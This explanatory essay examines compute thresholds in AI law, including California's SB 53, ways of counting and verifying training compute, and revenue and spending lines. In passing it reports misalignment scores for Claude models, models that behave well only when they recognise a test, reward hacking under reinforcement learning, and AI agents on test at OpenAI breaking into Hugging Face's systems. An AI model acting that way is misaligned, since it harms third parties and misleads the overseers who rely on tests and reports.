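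### From capability to risk

The second half of the first premise is that more capable models are riskier. In 2024 Sara Hooker, then a researcher at the AI company Cohere, questioned whether training compute tracks risk and warned that compute thresholds could soon become obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that she identified real difficulties but overlooked how limited a role existing laws give these thresholds. They concede, however, that compute is "a crude proxy for model capabilities and an even cruder proxy" for the risk of large-scale harm.

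They give two reasons for the link. Many abilities can be used for good or harm, so a model that is better at finding software flaws is better at both repairing and exploiting them. More people also come to rely on a capable model, so its failures can do more harm. Both reasons concern what a model can do and how much depends on it, rather than how well it behaves, and larger models may behave better. IT之家 reports that Kaplan also gave automated misalignment scores, which measure how often a model acts against its developer's intentions, for four recent Claude models. The score fell as the models got bigger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 and 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5 to 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

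Those figures show that "more compute, more risk" is too simple for at least one kind of risk, but they are not clear evidence against a compute line and don't overturn Heim and Koessler's premise. Kaplan himself warned that the models have become better at recognising when someone is testing them, so the larger ones may be behaving well only because they recognise the test. A model that misbehaves less often may also still carry the greater risk if it can do far more damage each time.

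Transformer's 2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* quotes California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asking whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations or on a system's "actual risks". He still signed SB 53, which includes a compute threshold, the following year.

### Early, cheap and open to checking

The premises about measurement have held up better. Even Epoch AI, despite its criticisms, says that developers allocate compute roughly in advance, that others can audit it afterwards, and that it allows comparisons between companies. Heim and Koessler admit that developers have no standard method for counting compute, but argue that small differences in method seldom matter because training runs grow about fourfold a year. This is true for developers that far exceed a threshold, but less so for those that stop close to it.

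A developer can tell before training whether a model will cross a legal compute threshold, partly because the threshold doesn't account for everything that affects capability and risk. When Birch plans a run of 0.99 × 10^26 operations, it can tell that it will stay under California's threshold, but not how much reasoning training will improve the model or what customers will build with it.

When Heim and Koessler say that outsiders can verify compute, they mainly mean the companies that supply it, such as cloud providers, which can see how much their customers use. Other outsiders have generally overestimated the compute behind Claude, according to Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that Claude Mythos was trained with about 10^27 operations, assuming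 that Anthropic ran some 300,000 chips for three months at 40 percent of full speed. Anthropic has not said whether the estimate is right, and outsiders cannot tell from the model's behaviour.

Whether a developer has evaded a compute threshold also depends on how evasion is defined. Heim and Koessler do not count finding a more efficient training method as circumvention, because the whole field gradually becomes more efficient. That seems fair to the developer, but for the regulator, a dangerous model that falls below the threshold through honest progress is as much of a miss as one that a company hid. Transformer's article calls it hard to imagine that a company would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it.

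### The line as a first filter

Defenders of compute lines can accept nearly all these criticisms and still want the line. In Transformer's version of the argument, a regulator has to decide which models to test for dangerous abilities, and testing is slow and expensive. Without a threshold, every new model would need testing, including thousands that obviously cannot help anyone build a weapon, and many startups could not afford it as OpenAI and Google could. Other simple measures, such as the number of users, are less closely related to ability, and a regulator can know them only after release. On this argument, the state should test every model above the line and restrict only those in which the tests find dangerous abilities.

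Heim and Koessler would use the filter to identify potentially dangerous models for governments and to require the companies that train them to spend enough on understanding the risks. They would even allow some precautions to start at the compute threshold, provided a developer could drop them if they proved unnecessary.

Follow-up tests can correct a compute line's false alarms but not its misses, because models below the line are never tested. In the earlier example, the high line caught 8 of the 20 dangerous models, so even a perfect test would find only those 8. With the lower line, a test that detected nine in ten of the dangerous models above the line would find about 16 of the 20. A compute line used as a first filter should therefore be set low.

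California's law is also only partly a filter of this kind. Developers above the threshold must explain how they handle catastrophic risks, but the statute does not require their models to go on to government testing. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill prescribed no particular standards for these disclosures. Because the duties are light, false alarms impose little burden, which is another reason to set the threshold low.

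In 2024, the factual premise of the filter argument seemed safe. Transformer's article said that the frontier language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, so any new danger would probably appear first in models above a high compute threshold.

### What Anthropic disclosed

On 4 December 2026 McCandlish said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations. According to IT之家, he said that these included some models that advanced the frontier of AI capability, and that some were well below the figure. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms rather than more compute. Kaplan repeated the claim the same day.

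McCandlish gave no totals for individual models and did not explain how Anthropic counts compute. A company that left out synthetic data, reward models or the training of a larger teacher model would get a lower number than one that included them, and SB 53 is unclear about whether some of these count. No outside body appears to have checked the claim, and Kaplan is not an independent witness because he is McCandlish's colleague. Anthropic may also have welcomed the chance to call its training more efficient than its rivals'. In the claim's favor, McCandlish said that publishing the information would hurt Anthropic competitively, and the policy he drew from it would put more of the company's own models under regulation.

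The claim is consistent with an earlier statement by Anthropic. In 2025 the company told Ethan Mollick, a business professor, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. Anthropic added that future models would be much bigger.

If McCandlish is right, California's compute threshold has missed models that the legislature meant to include. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* sets out the statute's instructions for its yearly review, under which the definition of "frontier model" is meant to cover models at the frontier of AI development. McCandlish says that several Claude models advanced the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations, which would make them false negatives by that test.

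If every Claude model of 2026 belonged at the frontier, his statement that most were under the line means the line caught fewer than half of them. Its sensitivity for this one company would then be below 50 percent. If only a few belonged at the frontier, the sensitivity could be higher or lower, depending on which ones, so his statement alone doesn't give an error rate.

A compute threshold can miss a model and still cover its developer. "Most" implies that at least one 2026 model was not under the line, and one such model is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer. Anthropic would then have to publish its safety framework, but not a separate report for each smaller model. A rival that trained every model as efficiently and never built a large one would be exempt from both requirements. DeepSeek, whose models the Carnegie Endowment placed below the line in 2025, may be in that position.

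McCandlish went further and blamed reliance on the 10^26 line alone for leaving a July 2026 attack unregulated. AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, also reports that SB 53 did not cover the attack. But Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) points instead to the law's high bar for which incidents a company must report. If that bar is why SB 53 did not apply, a lower compute line would not have brought the attack under the law, and the attack does not show that compute is a bad proxy for capability.

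### Pairs on opposite sides

The best way to test whether compute thresholds treat similar models unequally would be to list models by training compute and capability score, then count the pairs with similar scores on opposite sides of each threshold. But most AI companies keep their compute figures secret for competitive reasons, so the count would rely on a few disclosed figures and many guesses. This secrecy also makes it hard to know how many models have passed 10^25 or 10^26 operations.

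Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 are an example of a pair that such a count would examine. They score 140 and 137 on Anthropic's version of the index. Anthropic has said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet used fewer than 10^26 operations. GPT-4.5 had a much lower pretraining loss than its predecessors, which suggests a large training run but doesn't establish the number of operations. If it used more than 10^26, California's law covers GPT-4.5 but not the slightly stronger Claude model. If it used less, the law covers neither, though it might then be missing two models it should cover. Under the EU's 10^25 threshold, the result would depend on whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet used more than 10^25 operations, which Anthropic's statement doesn't settle.

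A three-point gap is also small enough that a different choice of tests could change the ranking. The comparison is stronger evidence that the models are similar than that one is better.

### How a fixed line ages

Training methods improve, so a given ability needs less compute each year, and models that have it start to fall below a fixed line. Developers also spend more, so their training runs grow and more models cross the line.

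Suppose a dangerous ability needs *C* operations of training compute today, and better methods divide that requirement by *g* each year. After *t* years the ability needs *C*/*g*ᵗ. The table uses invented figures, with *C* at 10^26 and *g* at 3. It compares two invented companies, Cedar, which quadruples its training compute each year, and Elm, which always trains with 2 × 10^25 operations. The line stays at 10^26 operations.

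| Year | Operations needed for the ability | Cedar's run | Cedar's result | Elm's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^25 | Harmless, not covered | Harmless, not covered |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 | Dangerous, missed | Harmless, not covered |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^26 | Dangerous, caught | Dangerous, missed |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 9.6 × 10^26 | Dangerous, caught | Dangerous, missed |

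The line sorts both models correctly at first. It then misses Cedar for a year, until Cedar's growing budget puts it over the line, and misses Elm from year 2 on. It catches two of the five dangerous models in the table. A line at 10^25 would catch all five but add three false alarms in the first two years. That lower line would also start to fail shortly after year 2, when the ability needs less than 10^25 operations and a company smaller than Elm could have it without crossing the line.

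The direction of the error depends on what the law targets. The table assumes a fixed level of capability. If the target is instead the moving frontier, growing training budgets push outdated models over the threshold, a problem the EU's fixed threshold also has. The law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warns that SB 53 could come to cover a widening group of developers for this reason. The same threshold can also catch an ordinary model that was trained inefficiently and miss a frontier model that was trained efficiently.

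The rate of improvement may not stay constant. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast in late 2026 as a year earlier. That finding measures overall progress, so it can't be used as a value for *g*. But McCandlish expects AI systems to do more of the research on algorithms, so capabilities could advance faster even if training runs do not grow much. In the table, raising *g* from 3 to 10 would lower the required compute to 10^25 after one year.

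Epoch AI doubts that regular updates to a compute threshold will be enough. It says they would be if only pretraining methods were improving, but developers keep finding new ways to use compute, and nobody understands well how these combine. A legislature that updates its threshold on schedule might therefore still count the wrong operations.

### Lower it, raise it or drop it

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it asked lawmakers to cover a wider range of models in future, La Nación's *Respaldada por Anthropic* reports. Since June 2026 it has proposed a lower threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers, the same as the EU's. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic, his company, more than most because he believes it trains more efficiently than others, and he considers this larger effect reasonable.

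Limiting the lower line to large developers partly answers the usual objection. By the earlier formula, if one in ten of the newly covered models were dangerous, a miss would have to be more than nine times as harmful as a false alarm to justify the change. Large companies can handle a false alarm more easily, and a mid-sized model from a leading laboratory is probably more capable than one of the same size from a newcomer, so a larger share of the newly covered models would be dangerous than if the line applied to every developer. Nobody has published a figure for that share. Since some Claude models were well below 10^26, a few may also be below 10^25.

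The proposal would also leave the treatment of small companies with efficient models unchanged, which some people see as an advantage. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for its limited scope, although it says the law's definition of a frontier model could be better. Transformer's article described a hypothetical threshold that would rise slowly so that only a few of the largest developers ever had to comply.

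Heim and Koessler list reasons to raise or lower a compute threshold. More efficient training is a reason to lower it. Regulators should consider raising it if experience shows that the models above it are not very risky, or if cheaper computing brings many companies above it that can't easily bear the burden of regulation. Heim and Koessler would also consider how many people want to misuse AI and how well society could cope, neither of which depends on how a company trained its model. A country with better defences against cyberattacks could reasonably accept a higher threshold.

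One fix would be to adjust the operation count for the efficiency of the training methods, a measure known as effective compute. A model that used 5 × 10^25 operations with methods twice as efficient as an agreed baseline would score 10^26. Heim and Koessler agree that effective compute would track risk more closely than a raw count, but it is much harder to measure because someone has to work out how efficient the methods are.

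In OpenAI's post, Pachocki proposed using pretraining loss instead. He wants developers to agree on limits that none of them will cross until they can monitor AI behaviour better, which would make loss the basis of a cap rather than of a reporting duty. Loss has a clear advantage over compute because it falls when pretraining methods improve as well as when training runs grow. A METR employee, quoted by thezvi and speaking for himself, thought it much better than compute for this reason. But loss doesn't reflect reasoning training, as Pachocki acknowledges, and companies measure it on different data. SB 53's compute count includes reasoning training but doesn't reflect better methods. A model that improved through both reasoning training and better pretraining methods could therefore be more capable than either measure indicates.

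Kaplan objected that a limit on loss alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to seek a high score instead of doing its task. Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pretraining would create the same incentive. Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including tests of finished models and checks on how fast AI is speeding up AI research. A panel that advised Newsom in November 2026 made a similar recommendation. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that the panel wants developers to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development.

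Fewer of the people who have studied compute closely support dropping it entirely. Epoch AI suggests regulating particular uses of AI, or whole organisations, so that less depends on the compute count, but it still expects the most advanced abilities to appear among the developers that spend the most on compute. This is compatible with McCandlish's disclosure, because Anthropic spends enormous sums on computing, and a company can be among the biggest spenders overall while training a frontier model in a run of less than 10^26 operations. The evidence supports the idea that compute matters better than it supports a threshold for a single training run.

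California's first official review of its compute threshold is due by 1 January 2027. The California Department of Technology said it would consider only public comments received before 1 June 2026, six months before McCandlish's statement. But the statute requires the department to assess recent evidence, so it could still consider the disclosure, and could ask Anthropic for the totals that McCandlish left out.

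## Measuring compute and checking that a limit is kept

McCandlish did not explain how Anthropic counted the operations used to train its 2026 models. A developer can calculate the total from the model and its training data, or from the chips it used.

### Two ways to count

The calculation from the model is the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter and token. Two of the six go into predicting the next token, and the other four into working out how to adjust the parameters. With *P* parameters and *D* tokens, the total compute *C* is:

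*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

The calculation from the hardware is:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

Here *N* is the number of chips, *L* is how many seconds they run, and *H* is each chip's peak speed in operations per second. *U* is utilisation, the average share of that peak speed the chips reach. It is well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

If Elm, the invented company that always trains with about 2 × 10^25 operations, trains a model with 300 billion parameters on 11 trillion tokens, the first formula gives 6 × (3 × 10^11) × (1.1 × 10^13), or 1.98 × 10^25. If that run used 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, for 58 days (about 5 million seconds) at 40 percent utilisation, the second formula gives 2.00 × 10^25.

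Real calculations rarely agree this closely. The first formula suits dense models, which use every parameter to process each token. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts" that use only some of their parameters for each token, so using the full parameter count in the formula overestimates their compute.

The hardware formula depends heavily on utilisation, which people often have to assume. In one worked example, the European Commission assumes 50 percent utilisation for a language model that needed 370,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, and calculates 6.5 × 10^23 operations. At 35 percent, the answer would be about 4.6 × 10^23. An outsider could also get the peak speed wrong by a factor of two by guessing the wrong number format, because a chip typically works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with more precise 16-bit ones. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever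 its precision.

### What the Commission counts

Someone must decide which work to count before using a formula to calculate compute. For the 10^25 line, the Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, though its 2025 guidelines list some exceptions.

| Providers count | Providers may leave out |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and anything else that updates the parameters | Tests that only diagnose the model |
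| Generating private synthetic data, including samples they discard | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training earlier models whose parameters they build into the new one | Training a teacher model for distillation |
| | Training reward models and other auxiliary models |
| | Exploratory research that helps only through what people learn from it |
| | Repeating calculations to save memory |

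If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute used to generate all 100. But the total for Alder's distilled student model would leave out the 2 × 10^26 operations that Alder used for the teacher model.

For the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, the Commission counts only compute that directly updates the parameters, so the same model can have two different official compute totals.

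Because repeated calculations are exempt, the legal count can be lower than the physical one. Developers often discard intermediate results to free up memory and calculate them again later. Redoing the whole prediction step raises the total from six operations per parameter per token to eight. A perfect meter on Elm's chips would then show a third more operations than Elm has to report, even though both counts are correct.

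The *Appendixes* to Keep the Future Human, an essay on controlling AI development, start from a broader idea, tracing the computations on which a model's output depends. Read literally, that would include the training of teacher models and reward models. Such a count would capture more of what made a model capable, but it would require records of much more work, some of it by other companies.

The Commission expects providers to document their assumptions but lets them choose their own method, as long as they judge the result to be accurate within 30 percent of the reported figure. A provider that reports 0.90 × 10^25 could therefore have used anything from 0.63 to 1.17 × 10^25. If the reported figure is between about 0.77 and 1.43 × 10^25, the model could be on either side of the European line. The Commission nonetheless asks for two significant figures in a notification, such as 2.3 × 10^25.

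Providers must make their first estimate of a model's training compute before the main pretraining run. If they expect it to pass 10^25 FLOP, they must notify the Commission within two weeks. Otherwise, they should keep counting throughout the model's life, because any later training they do adds to the same total. A company that pretrains a model below the threshold can cross it months later by adding a large amount of reasoning training.

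### Estimates from outside

A developer knows how many chips it used and for how long. Its report can still be wrong if it misunderstood the counting rules or lied. The Commission can fine a provider that fails to notify it. An outsider usually has to guess every number in the formula. If Anthropic trained Claude Mythos with half as many chips for half as long as the LessWrong estimate assumed, the true figure would be a quarter of that estimate.

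Errors in the inputs multiply, though some will cancel out. Suppose an outsider's guess for each of the four inputs is within a factor of 1.7 of the truth 95 percent of the time, and the errors are independent. The estimate of total compute will then be within a factor of about 3 of the truth 95 percent of the time.

Now suppose a regulator relies on readings with that much noise to enforce a line at 10^25. Assume also that the errors are log-normal, so a reading of twice the true value is as likely as a reading of half of it. If the true compute is *X* and the line is *T*, the chance of a reading below the line is:

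Φ(−ln(*X*/*T*) / σ), where σ = ln 3 / 1.96 ≈ 0.56

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. For Elm's run of 2 × 10^25, ln 2 divided by 0.56 is about 1.24, and 11 percent of the curve lies below −1.24, so the regulator would read the run as under the line about one time in nine. The table compares these readings with more accurate ones that are within a factor of 1.3 of the truth 95 percent of the time, which is roughly the Commission's margin for self-reports.

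| True compute | Chance of a reading below 10^25, within a factor of 3 | Chance of a reading below 10^25, within a factor of 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 × 10^25 | 57% | 78% |
| 1.1 × 10^25 | 43% | 24% |
| 2 × 10^25 | 11% | Less than one in a million |
| 5 × 10^25 | 0.2% | Practically zero |

With the noisier readings, the regulator would detect a run of 1.1 × 10^25 only about half the time, and would mistake a legal run of 0.9 × 10^25 for one over the limit 43 percent of the time. The more accurate readings are much better at catching runs at twice the limit, but they still miss about a quarter of runs that are 10 percent over.

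A cautious regulator might accuse a developer only if a run exactly at the limit would have less than a 5 percent chance of producing a reading as high as the developer's. With the noisier readings, the regulator would need a reading of at least about 2.5 × 10^25, which Elm's run would produce only about a third of the time. A developer would have to use about 6.3 × 10^25 operations, roughly six times the legal limit, before the regulator had a 95 percent chance of catching it.

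Averaging several readings would help if their errors were independent. With four such readings, the chance of mistaking Elm's run for a legal one would fall from 11 percent to less than 1 percent. But outsiders tend to rely on the same news about chip purchases and the same assumptions about utilisation. If they have generally overestimated the compute behind Claude, as McCandlish says, an average of their estimates will also be too high. They rarely find out how wrong they were, because companies keep most of the true figures secret.

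### Caps on training and on research

These errors matter more when a law or treaty forbids training above a line than when it only requires a report. Several groups have proposed such limits. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "pause button" that would stop anyone from training a model above a set amount of compute. It mentions two figures that often appear in regulatory proposals: 10^25 operations for a training run and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster of chips.

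The 10^20 figure limits how many operations a cluster can perform per second, while the 10^25 figure limits the total for a run. A cluster at the speed limit has about 100,000 chips like Elm's, and at 40 percent utilisation it would pass 10^25 operations in just under three days. A cluster a tenth of that size would be well under the speed limit but would still pass 10^25 in 29 days. An inspector can therefore confirm that a cluster is small enough by counting its chips, but needs to know what the chips did, and for how long, to confirm that a run stayed within its limit.

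For small operators, though, a chip count can be enough. Even at full speed, chips like Elm's need a combined total of about 2.8 million hours to perform 10^25 operations. An operator whose chips have worked for less than that cannot have broken the limit on its own, whatever it was running. With 1,000 such chips, reaching the limit would take at least 116 days. Before then, an inspector could clear the operator without seeing any code, provided that those were all its chips and that 10^15 operations per second was their top speed in any number format. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, proposes that intelligence agencies look for large data centres that other countries have not declared.

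A cap on training compute would also need regular revision. Al Ramiah and colleagues would lower it whenever a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than before. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, argues that a lasting halt would have to cover algorithms and data as well as compute, so that progress in one did not offset limits on another.

Some proposals from 2026 limit how companies divide their compute instead of how much they use for one model. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that frontier companies might have to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for published safety research. That would leave about 5 percent for making models more capable. A simpler version would require companies to use 100 percent of their compute to serve outside customers, which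 would amount to a pause.

The 5 percent allowed for capabilities is what remains after the much larger shares for customers and safety, so small errors in measuring those shares have a large effect on it. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and claims to spend 95 on customers and safety. If auditors wrongly accept 4 percent of those 95 units, the company spends 8.8 units on capabilities instead of 5, or 76 percent more than the rule allows. Safety research can also make models more capable. The AI Futures Project assumes in its calculations that this research would help as much as spending another 5 percent of compute on capabilities, which would double the effective share.

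The AI Futures Project would require companies to publish the code and results of their safety research, with limited exceptions, so that auditors don't have to decide whether each experiment is really about safety. A company that did capabilities research and labeled it safety would be giving that research to its rivals. Companies might keep their best methods out of the safety work to protect them, which would make the work less useful. The project would therefore start with a safety share of perhaps 5 percent and raise it if the arrangement worked.

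Another of its options would let companies use an AI model in their research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Each of these limits needs different measurements.

| Limit | What a verifier has to measure | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on a cluster's speed | The number and type of chips, and which ones work together | A small cluster can run for longer |
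| Cap on one training run | Chip-hours, utilisation, and which hours belong to the same model | Better methods can make a smaller run just as capable |
| Halt to all training | The type of work on every chip | The verifier may not know about every chip |
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | Chip-hours for each purpose, across the whole company | A small error in a large share can hide a lot of research |
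| Minimum age for models used in research | Which model does which work, and when its training ended | An older model may still speed up research a great deal |

A company-wide share also has to include inference, the computing a model does when people use it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that existing compute thresholds count only training. Auditors could not use those counts to work out what percentage of a company's computing went to customers.

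Chips could measure some of their own computation. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a meter inside a chip that records a quantity such as clock cycles. A protected part of the chip would sign each reading with a secret cryptographic key, and a verifier could use the matching public key to confirm that the reading came from that chip. The signed total would not show which model the cycles were used for, or for what purpose.

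The Institute for Progress warns that unless verification improves, "pacing" AI development could in practice mean pausing it. Crude limits are easier to check. Any training violates a complete halt, but to check a cap or a minimum share, the verifier has to measure the amount of compute and decide what it was for.

### Telling training from other work

Researchers have begun to test whether they can recognise training from a chip's physical behaviour, without seeing the code or data. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power draw, temperature and memory use. They took the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of chip. The runs included training, inference and unrelated work such as video processing and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier separated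 training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy and wrongly labelled 3.06 percent of non-training work as training.

The classifier would produce many false alarms if training jobs were rare. Suppose a data centre ran 10,000 permitted jobs and 100 forbidden training jobs, and the classifier caught all 100. It would also flag about 306 of the permitted jobs, so only about a quarter of its alarms would be correct. An inspector would have to follow up on about 400 jobs instead of all 10,100.

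The readings in that study pass through software that the operator may control. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead measured the current with a probe clamped around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for language models absent from its training data. Parameter updates were especially easy to recognise because they leave a distinctive pattern in the current.

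Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried a different approach on the same type of chip. He trained a monitor only on an operator's declared work and had it raise an alarm at anything else, so he did not need examples of forbidden training. He hid 188 bursts of training inside declared inference, and the monitor caught all of them, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

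At a rate of one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 10,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour. That rate is based on a single alarm, so the real number could be much lower or higher. The model in the test also had just 168 million parameters, compared with the 300 billion in Elm's example.

The method depends on good recordings of the declared work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings entirely, the monitor sounded an alarm during almost all idle time, so the fault was obvious. But when he left it out of only the recordings used to define normal activity, and kept it in those used to set the alarm level, the monitor missed all 188 bursts. Because it also raised no false alarms, it would have seemed to be working perfectly. A verifier can guard against this particular fault by running some known training and checking that the alarm goes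 off. The working monitor flagged all of the known training, and the faulty one flagged 0.17 percent of it.

Putting a probe on every chip would be expensive and intrusive, so *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests whether a single power meter for the whole building could detect training instead. In large training runs, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results about once a second, which makes the building's power use rise and fall. In simulations, the paper's method detected at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Checking every five minutes would produce about three false alarms a day.

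The result comes entirely from simulated data, and Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge they used no measurements from a real facility with many chips. The main training run in their simulation accounted for 90 percent of the AI work's peak power, which makes it easier to detect than a smaller run in a busy data centre. Their method looks for a regular rhythm, so other work with a similar rhythm can trigger a false detection.

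None of these four studies monitored a data centre while it trained a frontier model, so their error rates may not apply to such a facility. According to the Institute for Progress, most promising verification technologies have not reached a working prototype, and by some optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world work on them. In some tests, deliberate evasion reduces detection considerably. Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor or control inference and judged none of them adequate against a highly capable state.

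The studies also measure the type of work, not its amount. To enforce a cap of 10^25 operations, a verifier would have to add up the hours classified as training, estimate utilisation, and establish which hours went into the same model. Even a perfect classifier would not solve the last two problems.

### The 150-kiloton test ban

The United States and the Soviet Union had to enforce a numerical limit using imprecise measurements long before anyone proposed a cap on AI training. In 1974 they signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which banned underground nuclear weapons tests larger than 150 kilotons (equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT). Neither country could place instruments at the other's test sites, so each relied mainly on distant seismometers, which measure ground vibrations.

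Seismologists estimated the size of an explosion from the strength of these vibrations. The US government described the uncertainty as a factor of two, so a test that read as 150 kilotons was probably between 75 and 300. If the errors were log-normal and 95 percent of readings were within that factor, half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons would read as violations, and about one in five would read as more than 200 kilotons. The two governments had agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, but they had not settled what to do about a high reading from a test that might have been legal.

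In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations of the 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests. Many seismologists disagreed, because the usual formula for estimating an explosion's size from its seismic waves was based on American tests in Nevada. The rock deep below Nevada weakens seismic waves more than the rock below the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. A Soviet explosion therefore produced stronger distant vibrations than an American one of the same size, and the formula overestimated its size. More readings would not have fixed this, because the estimates from them would all have been too high for the same reason. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, concluded that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with the limit.

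That same year, each country let the other measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. The American team lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the speed of the crushing showed how large the explosion was. US officials put the method's accuracy at about 30 percent, which is also the margin the European Commission now allows for training compute. The measurements also gave seismologists explosions of known size that they could use to correct their distant readings. In 1990 the two governments agreed to allow on-site measurement of tests planned to exceed 50 kilotons, and the treaty came into force that December, 16 years after they signed it.

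AI regulators could correct outside estimates in a similar way. If an auditor counted the operations in one finished training run from the company's records, outsiders could compare their estimate with that count and adjust their assumptions about the company's chips and utilisation. A correction based on one company might not work for another, just as the Nevada formula did not work for Kazakhstan.

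The comparison with nuclear tests is too hopeful in one respect, because a training run is harder to detect from a distance. Instruments thousands of kilometres away can record a 150-kiloton explosion, which lasts an instant. Seismometers can't detect a training run, even though it can last for months and use several buildings. A government that wanted power readings from the run would need meters at the data centre before the training began.

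## Revenue and spending lines for companies

A regulator that cannot directly measure computing use in a data centre can still ask to see a company's accounts. California, New York and Illinois rely on accounts to apply the $500 million revenue line that determines which frontier developers have the heavier duties.

The revenue line mainly exists to exempt small firms. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that a compute line already exempts some of them, because the most compute-intensive models cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train. But a startup can spend its investors' money on one very large training run and still have few staff to write safety documents.

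Revenue is also easy to check, because accountants already calculate it and a company knows last year's figure soon after the new year starts. Brundage and colleagues say regulators use compute, revenue and spending more often than direct measures of capability partly because they are easier to administer and more predictable. There is still some room for argument about revenue, because a developer that sells its model through a cloud provider might record the customer's full payment or only its own share, depending on the contract. That difference could put the developer above or below $500 million.

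### Regulating the developer instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that regulation should rely mainly on company lines. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the last calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They expect such a line to need fewer updates than a compute line, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models do.

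A law that requires a report on each new model has to define "new", which is hard because developers constantly fine-tune, combine and re-release existing models. Under a rule that applies to companies, a developer could instead report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found in anything it was training or running, so the law would not need to define when a changed model counts as new.

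Many risks also come from the company as a whole. A developer might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its security, or let a foreign government steal a training method. It might run dozens of small models together, each below any compute line. It might connect a powerful agent that lacks information about biological weapons to a weaker model that has it. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. A bank's safe product can become dangerous overnight if the bank's controls fail, whereas a drug that has left the factory doesn't usually become riskier because its maker gets careless.

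A developer might try to stay under a spending line by dividing its costs among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already has tests for companies under common control, and that such a split would be obvious among the five to ten American firms at the frontier. Their answer seems right for subsidiaries but helps less with a laboratory whose rich backer owns only a minority stake.

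The more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies below the line. If a firm with a $50 million budget could build a model that helps people make biological weapons, a $1 billion line would miss it. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they "do not have any very good answer" to this problem. They argue that the largest developers would still need rules of their own, since the most advanced models would carry risks that others didn't. This supports using a company line alongside other rules, but it is a weak reason to make the line the only test of whether the law applies.

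Spending is also harder to check than revenue. The sample clause counts only research with the "express or foreseeable aim" of broad, human-like ability, so someone has to judge which projects have that aim.

### How California's line reached $500 million

The revenue line in SB 53 started at $100 million. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the increase to $500 million among changes that legislators made to address opponents' concerns. They also removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and required a shorter transparency report from frontier developers below the revenue line. So the $500 million figure seems to have come from bargaining, and the analysis doesn't connect it to any estimate of risk.

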